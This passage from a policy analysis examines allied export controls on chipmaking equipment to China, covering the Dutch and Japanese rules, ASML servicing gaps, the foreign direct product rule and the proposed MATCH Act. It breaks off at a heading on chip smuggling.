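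Both governments announced controls that March. Japan's rules covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment and took effect in July. The Dutch rules took effect on 1 September and covered the better immersion DUV machines, from ASML's NXT:2000i upwards. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, did not mention China in her letter to parliament and promised to consider licence applications individually.

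The delay between announcement and enforcement gave Chinese factories time to import more equipment. Using Chinese customs data, the Financial Times found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and that most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of this growth would have happened anyway. ASML also had a Dutch licence to keep shipping two of its newly restricted models until the end of 2023. The government partially revoked the licence shortly before it expired, which ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) said affected a small number of customers.

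The United States soon went further than its partners. In October 2023 it began restricting two older ASML machines, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained American parts. Dutch MPs asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled with two sets of licences, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). In September 2024 the Netherlands put both machines on its own export control list, and ASML now applies to The Hague instead of Washington for these licences. The Dutch government widened the list again in April 2025 to include some measuring and inspection equipment.

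Washington got most of the machines it wanted onto the Dutch export control list, but the last stage looks more like coercion than agreement. The Dutch adopted a restriction that the United States was already imposing on a Dutch company, and in return regained control of the licensing.

### What the allied rules still allow

The remaining differences matter because Chinese factories can use them to run older machines harder.

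ASML can still sell some immersion DUV machines in China. Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* explains that the company needs a licence to ship the more advanced models to certain Chinese companies, which leaves it free to sell to others. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House committee on China, complained that ASML planned to start shipping another machine, the NXT:1965i, to China by the end of the year. His letter, summarised in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), asked that the Dutch treat the 1965i at least as strictly as the 1980i at any Chinese factory. Moolenaar is a committed supporter of tighter controls, but the scarcest-tool model supports his concern. Without EUV, China's output of advanced chips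 depends on how many immersion machines it has, and even a slightly weaker machine lets it run more lithography passes.

Servicing is a larger gap. American engineers need a licence to work for China's advanced factories, but the Netherlands still lets ASML's engineers maintain and repair machines there. Digital Watch's *Netherlands aligns with US on ASML export restrictions* (2024) reports that the Netherlands does require licences for spare parts and software updates for machines that it has since restricted. The Dutch government could therefore withhold parts without banning engineers' visits. It has much less power over the engineers themselves, because the Dutch rule on help with unlisted goods covers only chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026).

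The allies also lack an equivalent of the US Entity List that they could use against Chinese chip companies. EU countries would have to use sanctions law to restrict a named company, and Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Unlike the United States, the Netherlands and Japan do not control unlisted machines bound for advanced factories. They can refuse a licence for a listed machine if they distrust the buyer, but an unlisted machine needs no licence.

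Japan and the Netherlands also have softer licensing policies than the United States. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not adopt the American presumption of denial, and the Dutch decide case by case. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China "items and services that U.S. competitor companies cannot." The Dutch have since narrowed that difference.

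### Do toolmakers' sales show backfilling?

If foreign companies had backfilled on a large scale, American toolmakers' sales to China should have fallen while Dutch and Japanese sales rose. Gregory Allen of CSIS collected the companies' financial reports from 2016 to 2024 and found that sales in China grew for all of them. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA increased their sales faster in China than in the rest of the world every year, though the 2024 figure is partly an estimate. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment, also did better in China than elsewhere.

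Allen attributes this to stockpiling by Chinese factories, which expected tighter rules and bought early. The companies' statements support his explanation. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were still working through earlier purchases. A Lam executive described similar behaviour the following month.

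So the totals do not show backfilling, but they are a poor test for it. They combine restricted machines for advanced factories with the much larger number of unrestricted machines for older kinds of chips. Tokyo Electron could have taken every order that Lam lost at China's advanced factories while Lam's total still rose because makers of car chips bought more. ASML's growth is even less informative, because ASML has no American competitor to replace. A proper test would compare American and Japanese sales of the same type of etching or deposition machine to the same factories, but the companies do not publish those figures.

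Allen's data show American companies replacing their exports from the United States with shipments from other countries. In 2016, the top three American firms' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times the value of all such equipment shipped to China from the United States. That ratio rose to 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, so roughly speaking, the share of their China sales shipped from the United States fell from nine-tenths to a third. Early versions of the controls applied mainly to goods shipped from the United States. In 2020, Rick Wallace, the chief executive of KLA, told investors that a new rule would affect tools made in California. KLA also had factories in Singapore and Israel. As critics of acting alone predict, the United States lost production while China kept its supply, though the replacement equipment came from the same American companies.

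In 2023, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6 percent of what customers in China bought, though the research firm Bernstein put the second figure at 15 percent. Nearly all of this equipment was for older kinds of chips. At that time, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could still deny China most advanced equipment if they acted together. As Chinese companies learn to supply the tools for more steps of chipmaking, the three governments can block China at fewer of them.

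### Can allies legally do more?

Governments sometimes say that their laws do not allow the controls the United States requests, and CSIS has published opposite accounts of whether that is true. In *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter write that the Dutch and Japanese governments "cannot apply unilateral controls" to items outside the Wassenaar lists. A year earlier, Allen and Isaac Goldston wrote that both governments can apply such controls and had already done so.

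EU and Japanese law support Allen and Goldston. The EU's export control regulation contains a common list based on international agreements, but Article 9 lets any member state ban exports of unlisted items or require a license for them for reasons of public security, as the official EUR-Lex summary, *Dual-use export controls*, confirms. The Netherlands cited Article 9 when it issued its rules on chipmaking equipment in June 2023. The EU's notice of May 2026 lists the Netherlands among the states that use the article, along with Germany, which controls certain dry-etching machines. In Japan, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government require permission for exports that could undermine international peace and security, whether or not the goods are on an international list. Japan used this act to control exports of 23 types of equipment.

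The Dutch record suggests that a new agreement on DUV machines would not need the "onerous and time-intensive" legislation that Benson and Linafelter also expect. The trade minister announced the September 2024 expansion on a Friday, and it took effect the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The 2025 expansion took about eleven weeks. Benson and Linafelter's claim that both countries prefer to act through international bodies is stronger, but a government can set aside this political preference, as both did in 2023.

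Whether the allies list more machines therefore depends mostly on their willingness, but they would need new laws to copy the rest of the American system. They cannot easily restrict their citizens' work in China's chip factories, and none has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so their companies may be able to supply a restricted buyer from a factory abroad. For example, after Japan began requiring individual licences in 2019 for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite.

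The EU also cannot impose such a control on its members. Each state decides for itself, although since October 2023 the European Commission has published the national lists, and any other member may then require licences for the same items (University of Liège, 2023). This makes it easier for willing governments to copy the Dutch list, but others need not. A Dutch list can achieve a lot on its own as long as ASML makes the machines in the Netherlands.

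### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea matters mainly because of memory. If SK Hynix and Samsung sold high-bandwidth memory freely to China, Micron's refusal to sell would achieve little. In December 2024, without waiting for Seoul to adopt equivalent controls, the United States applied American law to South Korean memory and chipmaking equipment, with a possible exemption if South Korea adopts such controls. Both South Korean companies also have large memory factories in China, which Beijing could threaten. Seoul already restricts technology transfers under a law that protects valuable industrial know-how, and it has used this law to stop companies from taking technology to China even where there was no direct military connection.

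Taiwan is closer to the American position. It restricts its citizens and companies from supporting China's chip industry, mostly through rules separate from its export controls. In June 2025 it also added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need government approval to supply them. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has publicly gone that far against named Chinese chip companies. Taiwan has stronger reasons to act, since China claims the island and TSMC competes directly with SMIC.

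### What holding back costs the allies

ASML's dependence on China is easy to overstate because China's share of its machine sales is larger than China's share of its total revenue. China accounted for 33 percent of machine sales in 2025, down from 41 percent in 2024, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. Benson and Linafelter put China's share of all revenue, including servicing and upgrades, at 27 percent. The two figures are consistent. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives €24.5 billion in machine sales and €32.7 billion in total revenue, so China paid about €8.1 billion for machines and €8.8 billion altogether.

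The difference, about €0.7 billion, is a rough estimate of what ASML earns from servicing and upgrading machines in China. A ban on servicing would cost the company far less than a ban on new sales, and could do more harm to factories that already have their machines.

ASML expects China to account for around 20 percent of its total sales in 2026 (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). At the start of the year, the company forecast total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, which would put its sales to China at about €7 billion to €8 billion. Any government would be reluctant to give up sales of that size by its most valuable company, particularly if it suspected that a Japanese or Chinese competitor would pick up part of the business.

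China has also put pressure on the Netherlands. Its ambassador there, Tan Jian, warned that China "won't just swallow" Dutch restrictions, and its Commerce Ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries when the Dutch government expanded its export control list in 2024. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China's response disrupted supplies of simple chips so badly that Honda had to stop production in Mexico. The dispute was not about ASML, but it showed Dutch ministers that retaliation over one company can disrupt unrelated industries.

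Sovereignty may now be as large an obstacle to allied cooperation as money. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would make allies adopt American equipment controls or face American restrictions on their companies. The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, says he shares American concerns about sensitive technology, but he told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". The Dutch government might well agree to some of these restrictions if they were negotiated rather than imposed by American law.

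### Should Washington compensate its allies?

Sojun Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies if it wants their cooperation to last. Park points to Japan, where some politicians and business leaders feared that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt companies that rely on Chinese customers. Uncertainty about American policy makes this worse, because an ally has less reason to give up equipment sales to China while Washington argues about whether Nvidia may sell chips there.

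Park is right that the costs are uneven. In the example of the two etching companies, the second supplier gives up twice as much as the first, and only the second supplier's government can make the first supplier's sacrifice worthwhile. Any payment over $100 million would leave the Japanese company better off withholding, and the United States might consider that cheap for stopping a factory.

The case for compensation looks weaker in light of ASML's accounts. Between 2024 and 2025 its machine sales to China fell by about €0.8 billion, while its sales everywhere else rose by about €3.6 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it had record sales of €11.7 billion, and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier to €5 billion. Demand from customers building AI data centres has more than made up for the lost sales to China. Allen argues that the controls generally work this way, because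 the world needs a certain number of wafers, and if China cannot buy the advanced machines to make them, someone else will. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly told investors in July 2024 that the company's forecasts depended on global demand for wafers and had no specific China element.

This holds better for advanced machines than for older ones. ASML's annual report describes demand for mainstream chips outside China as weak in 2025, and its DUV sales in China as stronger than expected. ASML can sell an EUV machine barred from China to a buyer in Taiwan or Arizona, but it may have no other buyer for an older DUV machine. Since the older machines are still in dispute, the next round of restrictions would probably cost ASML more per machine than the earlier ones did. Dassen has also warned that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster. A one-off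 payment would not compensate ASML for permanent competition.

There is also limited historical support for paying allies to cooperate. The Netherlands and Japan joined the controls in 2023 without any public compensation, and the Dutch expanded their control list in 2024 after Washington had acted alone. Pressure can evidently work, but it produced late and partial controls, gave Chinese factories months to stock up, and left the Dutch government publicly resisting the next request.

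The allies probably most need help with the risk of Chinese retaliation. The United States could promise to help replace materials that China cuts off, or to respond jointly when Beijing punishes one country. It could also lower its tariffs on allied goods, which would cost it some revenue but require no payment to a company with record profits. Any of these would take patient negotiation, but Benson and Linafelter report that BIS has lost many of the experts who handled earlier deals and has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments.

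## What the United States can do without its allies

The United States can restrict its own companies' exports without waiting for its allies, and it can use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to apply American law to goods that foreign companies make abroad. It can also restrict its own companies first in the hope that allied governments will follow.

These three approaches succeed or fail for different reasons, though they are often grouped together as "unilateral controls". A ban on American exports works if the buyer cannot replace them. The foreign direct product rule works if foreign companies need American technology more than they need Chinese customers. Imposing controls before allies do works only if it changes what the Dutch and Japanese governments decide.

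### How American law reaches a foreign machine

Suppose a Japanese company builds an etching machine in Japan and sells it to a chip factory in Shanghai for $5 million. No American company takes part in the sale, and the machine never passes through the United States. Whether the seller needs an American licence depends on several tests:

1. American content. The machine contains $400,000 of controlled American parts, or 8 percent of its price. Foreign goods going to China normally fall under US export law only if such parts exceed 25 percent of their value, so this machine escapes. BIS can lower the limit to zero for particular goods.
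2. Production. If the company made the machine directly from certain American software or technology, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology, the machine is a "direct product". American law can then reach it even if it contains no American parts.
3. The chips inside. Newer versions of the rule also cover a machine that contains a chip made in this way. An etching machine has many control chips, and nearly every chip factory in the world uses American tools, so few machines escape this test.
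4. The buyer. The rule applies only to certain goods going to certain destinations or companies. The same machine sold to a factory in Germany would need no American licence.
5. The country of export. BIS can exempt machines that leave from particular countries.

If the machine meets the tests and no exemption applies, the Japanese company has to apply to BIS for a licence and will probably not get one. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a company that ignores the rule risks fines, seizure of its assets and the loss of American technology. Losing American technology is the most serious of these for a toolmaker, which would struggle to build machines for any customer without American supplies.

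Huawei provides the clearest evidence that the FDPR can work. In 2020, BIS applied a version of the rule to chips that foreign foundries made for the company. TSMC, which earned more than a tenth of its revenue from Huawei, stopped taking its orders and made its last shipments that September. Huawei's revenue fell by nearly 29 percent in 2021. Taiwan's government did not have to pass any law. But Huawei had no other foundry that could make its best chips at the time, and TSMC had plenty of other customers for the capacity. A toolmaker left with unsold machines because it had no other buyers would find it harder to comply.

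### The 2024 exemption

BIS used the FDPR more cautiously on chipmaking equipment. Its December 2024 package extended American jurisdiction to several types of foreign-made machines, including those that merely contain a chip made with American technology, but it exempted machines shipped from 33 countries, among them Japan and the Netherlands. Machines shipped from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt.

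The exemption was meant for countries that had comparable controls or would adopt them. A government that restricted the same machines itself could spare its companies from dealing with BIS over licenses. This gave South Korea a reason to write its own rules, but it gave the Netherlands and Japan little reason to go further, since they already had the exemption.

The rule also depended on where a machine was shipped from, not who made it. ASM, the Dutch toolmaker, builds many of its machines in Singapore, so a machine shipped from there could need an American licence when an identical one from the Netherlands would not. For the machines it covered, the rule therefore closed part of the gap that Dutch and Japanese law leave for goods made abroad.

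### When acting alone is enough

A US export restriction can work without foreign help if an American company is the only supplier. That is nearly the case for leading AI chips, which is why BIS could restrict them in 2022 without first getting other countries' agreement. It is much less true of chipmaking equipment. A Dutch company holds the most complete monopoly in the industry, EUV lithography, so the Dutch government controls that advantage.

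The United States comes closer to being able to restrict chip design software on its own. In May 2025, the US government told the main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and the American-based software unit of Germany's Siemens, that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement about five weeks later as part of a trade deal. The restriction was too brief to show whether Chinese designers could have managed without the software, because they could keep using the copies they already had.

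A restriction can also work where other suppliers could eventually enter the market, if doing so would take them a long time. Lithography meets this condition for now, as CSIS estimates that China's own lithography production covers only about 1 percent of its needs. Etching does not meet it, because Tokyo Electron already sells competing machines and Chinese companies are catching up. Whether a delay is long enough depends on the aim. Five years would be enough for someone who thinks the next five years of AI development will be decisive, but not for someone who wants to deny China advanced chips permanently.

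The FDPR instead requires that the foreign company be unable to do without American technology. ASML looks very dependent on it. Its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes the light sources for its EUV machines and many of the lasers for its DUV machines. China is a bigger market for ASML than the United States, which supplied about 16 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to CSIS. But ASML needs American parts to serve its customers in every market.

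ASML depends less on the United States for DUV machines than for EUV machines. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, also makes lasers for DUV machines, so ASML could probably replace the American lasers within a few years if it had to. Replacing every chip, program and technique of American origin would be far harder.

Companies also have to obey their own governments. In June 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and a French subsidiary of the American company Dresser shipped compressors. The United States imposed penalties, then lifted the restrictions that November. American technology was as hard to replace in the short term as the sanctions' supporters had thought, but much of the equipment was already built, and the allied governments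 were willing to defy Washington. ASML's machines for future Chinese factories are not yet built, so the Netherlands would be in a weaker position to resist than Britain and France were.

### Moving first

The main precedent for acting first is October 2022, when Washington restricted American toolmakers before it had a deal with the Netherlands or Japan. Both countries adopted their own controls within a year.

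The earlier example of the two etching companies shows why this can work. If Japan had withheld its machines first, the American company would have filled the whole order and the factory would have opened anyway. If the United States moves first, Japan gives up twice as much in sales by joining, but joining then keeps the factory from opening.

By moving first, the United States also answers the suspicion any ally will have that it wants to push foreign companies out of China so that American ones can sell more there. In late 2022, American toolmakers were visibly losing business at China's advanced factories.

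Still, it's hard to say how much of the 2023 agreement came from the American example. The Netherlands had been withholding EUV machines from China since 2019. Dutch and Japanese officials were also responding to a threat, since they knew the United States could apply the FDPR to their toolmakers if talks failed. The October rule also restricted American citizens' work for China's advanced factories, so within days the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

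They also matched US controls late and only in part. ChinaTalk says that the United States usually adopts stricter controls first and gives the two countries time to catch up, and that Congress now thinks this grace period is over.

### The satellites that left out American parts

US export controls on satellites are the standard cautionary example of acting alone. In the mid-1990s, two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and members of Congress feared that the advice would improve Chinese missiles. Congress therefore moved commercial satellites onto the US list of military goods from March 1999. After that, a foreign satellite with even one listed American part needed a US licence, and the US government would not license launches on Chinese rockets.

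The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by building satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of them between 2005 and 2012. China kept its launch customers, and American component makers lost orders.

The amount of business American companies lost because of the rule is less certain. By one widely quoted count, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 73 percent in 1995 to about 25 percent in 2005, but that count starts four years before the rule. Industry association revenue figures show a smaller fall, from a little over 60 percent in the late 1990s to about 40 percent in the mid-2000s. Large American constellations such as Iridium and Globalstar had raised the earlier share, and demand for communications satellites collapsed with the telecoms bust. Customers ordered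 only around 20 large commercial satellites a year, so a single contract could move a company's share by 5 points.

In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies said the controls lost them roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales, about 1 percent of the industry's revenue. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had some reason to overstate the loss. Even the reported loss is much smaller than the drop in market share suggests, although it probably fell hardest on small component makers that relied on exports.

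It is also unclear whether the European satellites avoided American technology. In 2013, the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that included exporting controlled electronics without the right licences, and some of its parts had gone into satellites launched from China. Thales Alenia Space, one of Europe's most capable space companies, stopped offering the supposedly American-free model. After more than a decade of trying, it had not managed to remove every controlled part. Congress had meanwhile accepted that the rule was doing more harm than good. It let the government move most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export list in 2014 but kept the ban on exports to China.

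The satellite case is a better argument against broad, permanent controls than against the FDPR on chipmaking equipment. A satellite maker could escape the controls by buying a different part, while a toolmaker has to replace the part, the software used to design it and perhaps the machines used to make the chips inside it. Still, a company that expects American rules to keep expanding has a reason to start replacing American technology now, and the United States would see the results only years later.

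### What the MATCH Act would do

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would put a deadline on the allies' grace period. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 with sponsors from both parties. The sponsors of the Senate companion bill include Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. Negotiators later softened the proposal.

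The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) contains two kinds of restriction. One applies to machines and covers the whole of China, along with Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. This restriction would cover every immersion DUV machine, regardless of performance, and any other equipment that these countries cannot make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Even a factory making simple chips for washing machines could not buy an immersion machine. The original bill also covered all cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, but Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed that blanket ban.

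The other restriction would cover nearly everything American law can reach that is sent to certain factories. It would apply to any factory in China that makes advanced chips, any factory belonging to Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and China's own toolmakers. Both restrictions would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, unless another part of the definition covers them.

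That definition includes facilities belonging to any company with a joint venture or collaboration agreement with one of the named firms, even if the facility is outside China. Read literally, it could cover STMicroelectronics' factories in France, because the French-Italian company has Hua Hong make some of its chips. The sponsors probably did not intend this, but it may help explain why European governments worry about more than ASML.

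The original timetable leaves allied governments little time:

| Days after the bill becomes law | Required step |
|---|---|
| 60 | US agencies list the covered machines and factories |
| 90 | They brief Congress on talks with allies, including possible incentives |
| 150 | They certify that every allied supplier country has matching controls, or name those that do not |
| 240 | The latest deadline, if the agencies use a single 90-day waiver |

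If President Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the allies would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the waiver. The agencies could grant the waiver only if the defence and energy secretaries agreed and there was evidence that an ally was taking concrete steps. The law would expire after five years.

If any ally missed the deadline, the United States would extend its own controls to that country's machines. It could do this either directly through the FDPR or by restricting what foreign toolmakers do with essential American components. Under the second method, Cymer might need a licence to supply a laser for a machine bound for China. The bill would also count any American content above zero, so the Japanese etching machine, with 8 percent, would no longer be exempt for having too little.

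Certification requires matching controls from every allied country that makes covered equipment, and the definition is broad enough to include South Korea, Germany and probably several others. The bill's controls on machine exports would apply only to countries that had not aligned, but its ban on servicing has no such limit. If the Netherlands complied and South Korea did not, Dutch engineers could still need American licences to repair machines in China until the agencies chose to lift the requirement. It seems unlikely that every supplier country would be ready in 150 days, so the American fallback would probably apply to at least one of them.

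### Why servicing matters

The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and even advice on maintenance. Providing any of these at a covered factory would require a licence, which American officials would have to refuse. For machines on the countrywide list, the same policy would apply at any Chinese-owned factory.

FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that favours tougher policy on China, argues that DUV machines need constant maintenance by their makers' engineers and that a ban could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

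An earlier withdrawal suggests a slower effect. After the October 2022 rule, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, China's main maker of storage memory. YMTC's expansion suffered, but the company kept producing and later brought out more advanced chips. It had trained its own engineers, bought spare parts where it could and turned to Chinese suppliers. Huawei and SMIC would probably have more trouble, because lithography machines are more complicated than most of the equipment the American toolmakers had serviced at YMTC. "Within a few years" is possible, particularly if the ban also covered parts and software, but nobody outside ASML and its customers has good data on how quickly a machine deteriorates without servicing.

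### The supporters' case

Supporters start by claiming that China's advanced chipmaking depends on foreign immersion machines. FDD Action writes that Chinese companies have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and use them in repeated passes to make advanced chips. The claim of dependence is the best-supported part of the argument because China lacks EUV machines.

They then argue that the allies have left gaps and will not close them without a deadline. The gaps are real, but the claim about deadlines is more doubtful, because the Dutch have repeatedly tightened their controls without any American statute. However, they did so after pressure from Washington, and Chinese factories stocked up in the meantime. A deadline would at least limit how long the factories could stockpile, although Chinese buyers would also know how long they had once it was announced.

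Much of the bill's appeal in Congress comes from fairness. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Baumgartner's office, quotes Jefferson Shreve, a Republican co-sponsor, as saying that the measure "ensures fairness for American companies in this field". American companies and their representatives see no reason why Tokyo Electron should be able to service a factory in Shanghai if Lam cannot. Fairness is a good reason to want equal rules, but letting Lam back in would achieve it equally well.

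The argument also depends on American law being able to make foreign companies comply. It probably can for ASML and Tokyo Electron, at least for several years, because they rely on American components and have large customers in the United States, and neither would risk its whole business to keep part of its Chinese sales. It is less certain that the United States could detect quiet violations. BIS would have to find out, for example, whether a Dutch engineer had advised a Shanghai factory over the phone, probably without much help from a Dutch government that regarded the rule as illegitimate.

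Finally, supporters must believe that the gain is worth the retaliation and lost goodwill. This is the least certain step, and it depends heavily on how much delay one expects the controls to cause.

### Objections from Europe

The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in mid-November 2026, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It holds that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. It has not said that all of the bill's restrictions would be wrong if the Netherlands imposed them itself.

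Objections grew as a vote approached. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Dutch MPs wrote to Congress to argue that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise" beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, and sought European support against them. France has sided with the Netherlands, although the Dutch have made most of the public arguments. EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another.

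The economic objection is serious but easy to exaggerate. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is nearly all the company expects to sell in China in 2026, so it would have to lose almost the whole market to lose that much. ASML would keep some business with foreign-owned factories there, and demand elsewhere could replace some of the lost sales. The MPs' warning about the West's technological lead has the same weakness, since ASML's record sales to other customers leave it with plenty of money for research. The warning would be more persuasive if a broad American rule led toolmakers to avoid American suppliers, as Alcatel tried to do.

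Concerns about sovereignty are harder to address with figures. An ally that accepts American control of one company's exports has to consider what the United States will ask for next. A Dutch minister who gives in also has to defend the decision to voters, who may be less willing to support a policy written in Washington than the same policy written by their own government.

### The CSIS critique and the reply

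Benson and Linafelter make the fullest case against the bill in their CSIS analysis. Besides doubting that allies can align quickly, they object that the bill orders allies to align while the United States is imposing tariffs on them. They fear that European governments will expect to face tariffs, or lose weapons and intelligence, if they refuse. They also note that EU states enforce their own export controls, so China could punish the Netherlands alone while the rest of Europe stayed out of the dispute.

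Their most practical worry is the supply of memory chips. They cite a forecast that data centres will take about 70 percent of memory in 2026, and prices rose by around 90 percent in the first quarter. The Chinese chipmakers CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's machines, so cutting them off would reduce supply when American AI companies need more. They are surely right that supply would fall, but it is less clear by how much, because South Korean and American companies make most of the world's memory, and machines that lose their servicing would decline gradually. The bill's supporters would also say that weakening CXMT and YMTC is its purpose.

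Benson and Linafelter argue more broadly that the United States should sell China more critical technology, because dependence gives Washington leverage. They think restrictions reduce that leverage and speed up China's efforts to replace foreign tools. Yet they also report that China began requiring its factories in December 2025 to source at least half of their equipment domestically. China is pursuing independence while ASML still sells there, which weakens the case that continued sales would preserve its dependence for long. Washington also gains little from leverage it never uses. Their argument is stronger as a point about timing. A restriction does the most damage before a substitute exists, so the United States should use it for something it badly wants.

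Supporters reply that the bill puts diplomacy first. One endorsement published by the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) describes the approach as "through diplomacy if possible, but unilaterally if necessary". The bill's text partly supports this view. It requires US agencies to begin talks at once and lets them lift American controls on a country that aligns. An ally can keep its own licensing system as long as its rules have "the same practical effect" as the American ones.

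That flexibility would let the Netherlands decide how to refuse a licence, but not whether to refuse it. This would probably be enough for a government that already wanted tighter controls and needed political cover, but it would not satisfy one that objected to the restrictions themselves or to Congress setting the terms.

Threatening to act alone also seems more useful to the United States than doing it. If the Dutch align their controls with American ones, Dutch customs officers and licensing staff will help enforce them. Otherwise, BIS gets jurisdiction over thousands of foreign machines and service visits but has few people who can check them. A law that makes US action automatic if talks fail makes the threat more credible, but it leaves negotiators less room to accept a good deal that falls slightly short of the law's terms.

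### Nexperia and the cost to allies

The affiliates rule of September 2025 is a recent example of an American measure that also burdened others. It covered companies at least half owned by companies on the Entity List. Nexperia belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had listed in December 2024, so the rule threatened to cut Nexperia off from American goods.

The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia the day after the rule took effect. It said it feared the company's Chinese management would move technology and production out of Europe. Dutch court records showed that American officials had warned in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the restrictions. CSIS concludes that American pressure was partly responsible for the intervention. That seems fair, since the Dutch had their own concerns but Washington largely determined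 when they acted.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. The chips are cheap, but cars need hundreds of them, and carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America soon ran short. The United States suspended the affiliates rule in November as part of a truce in which China postponed new restrictions on rare earths. The Netherlands, which was not a party to that deal, suspended its own order later that month, but Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese halves were still in open conflict.

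The United States had used the rule to bargain, while Dutch ministers and foreign carmakers had dealt with much of the damage. A Dutch official could reasonably conclude that following Washington exposes the Netherlands to retaliation, and that Washington may later trade away the policy that provoked it. A statute such as the MATCH Act would reduce the second risk, because a president could not suspend it as easily as BIS suspended its rule, but it would not by itself protect the Netherlands from Chinese retaliation.

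### The defence bill

The MATCH Act's best chance of becoming law is the defence bill that Congress passes nearly every year. The negotiated text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published on 8 December, includes the MATCH Act and two measures on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The text also presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese chip factories, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which cites the South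 China Morning Post.

Reports that week disagreed about timing. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a warning from Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego that the MATCH Act was too broad and might miss the defence bill. The text released that evening did include the measure. The next day, the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to their inclusion, and a hearing about the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips had increased support in both parties.

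As of 9 December, neither chamber had passed the negotiated version. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week, and Sjoerdsma planned to spend 9 and 10 December in Washington lobbying against the MATCH Act. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill at a late stage. If Congress drops the MATCH Act and does not pass it separately before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

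## How chips are smuggled, and how many

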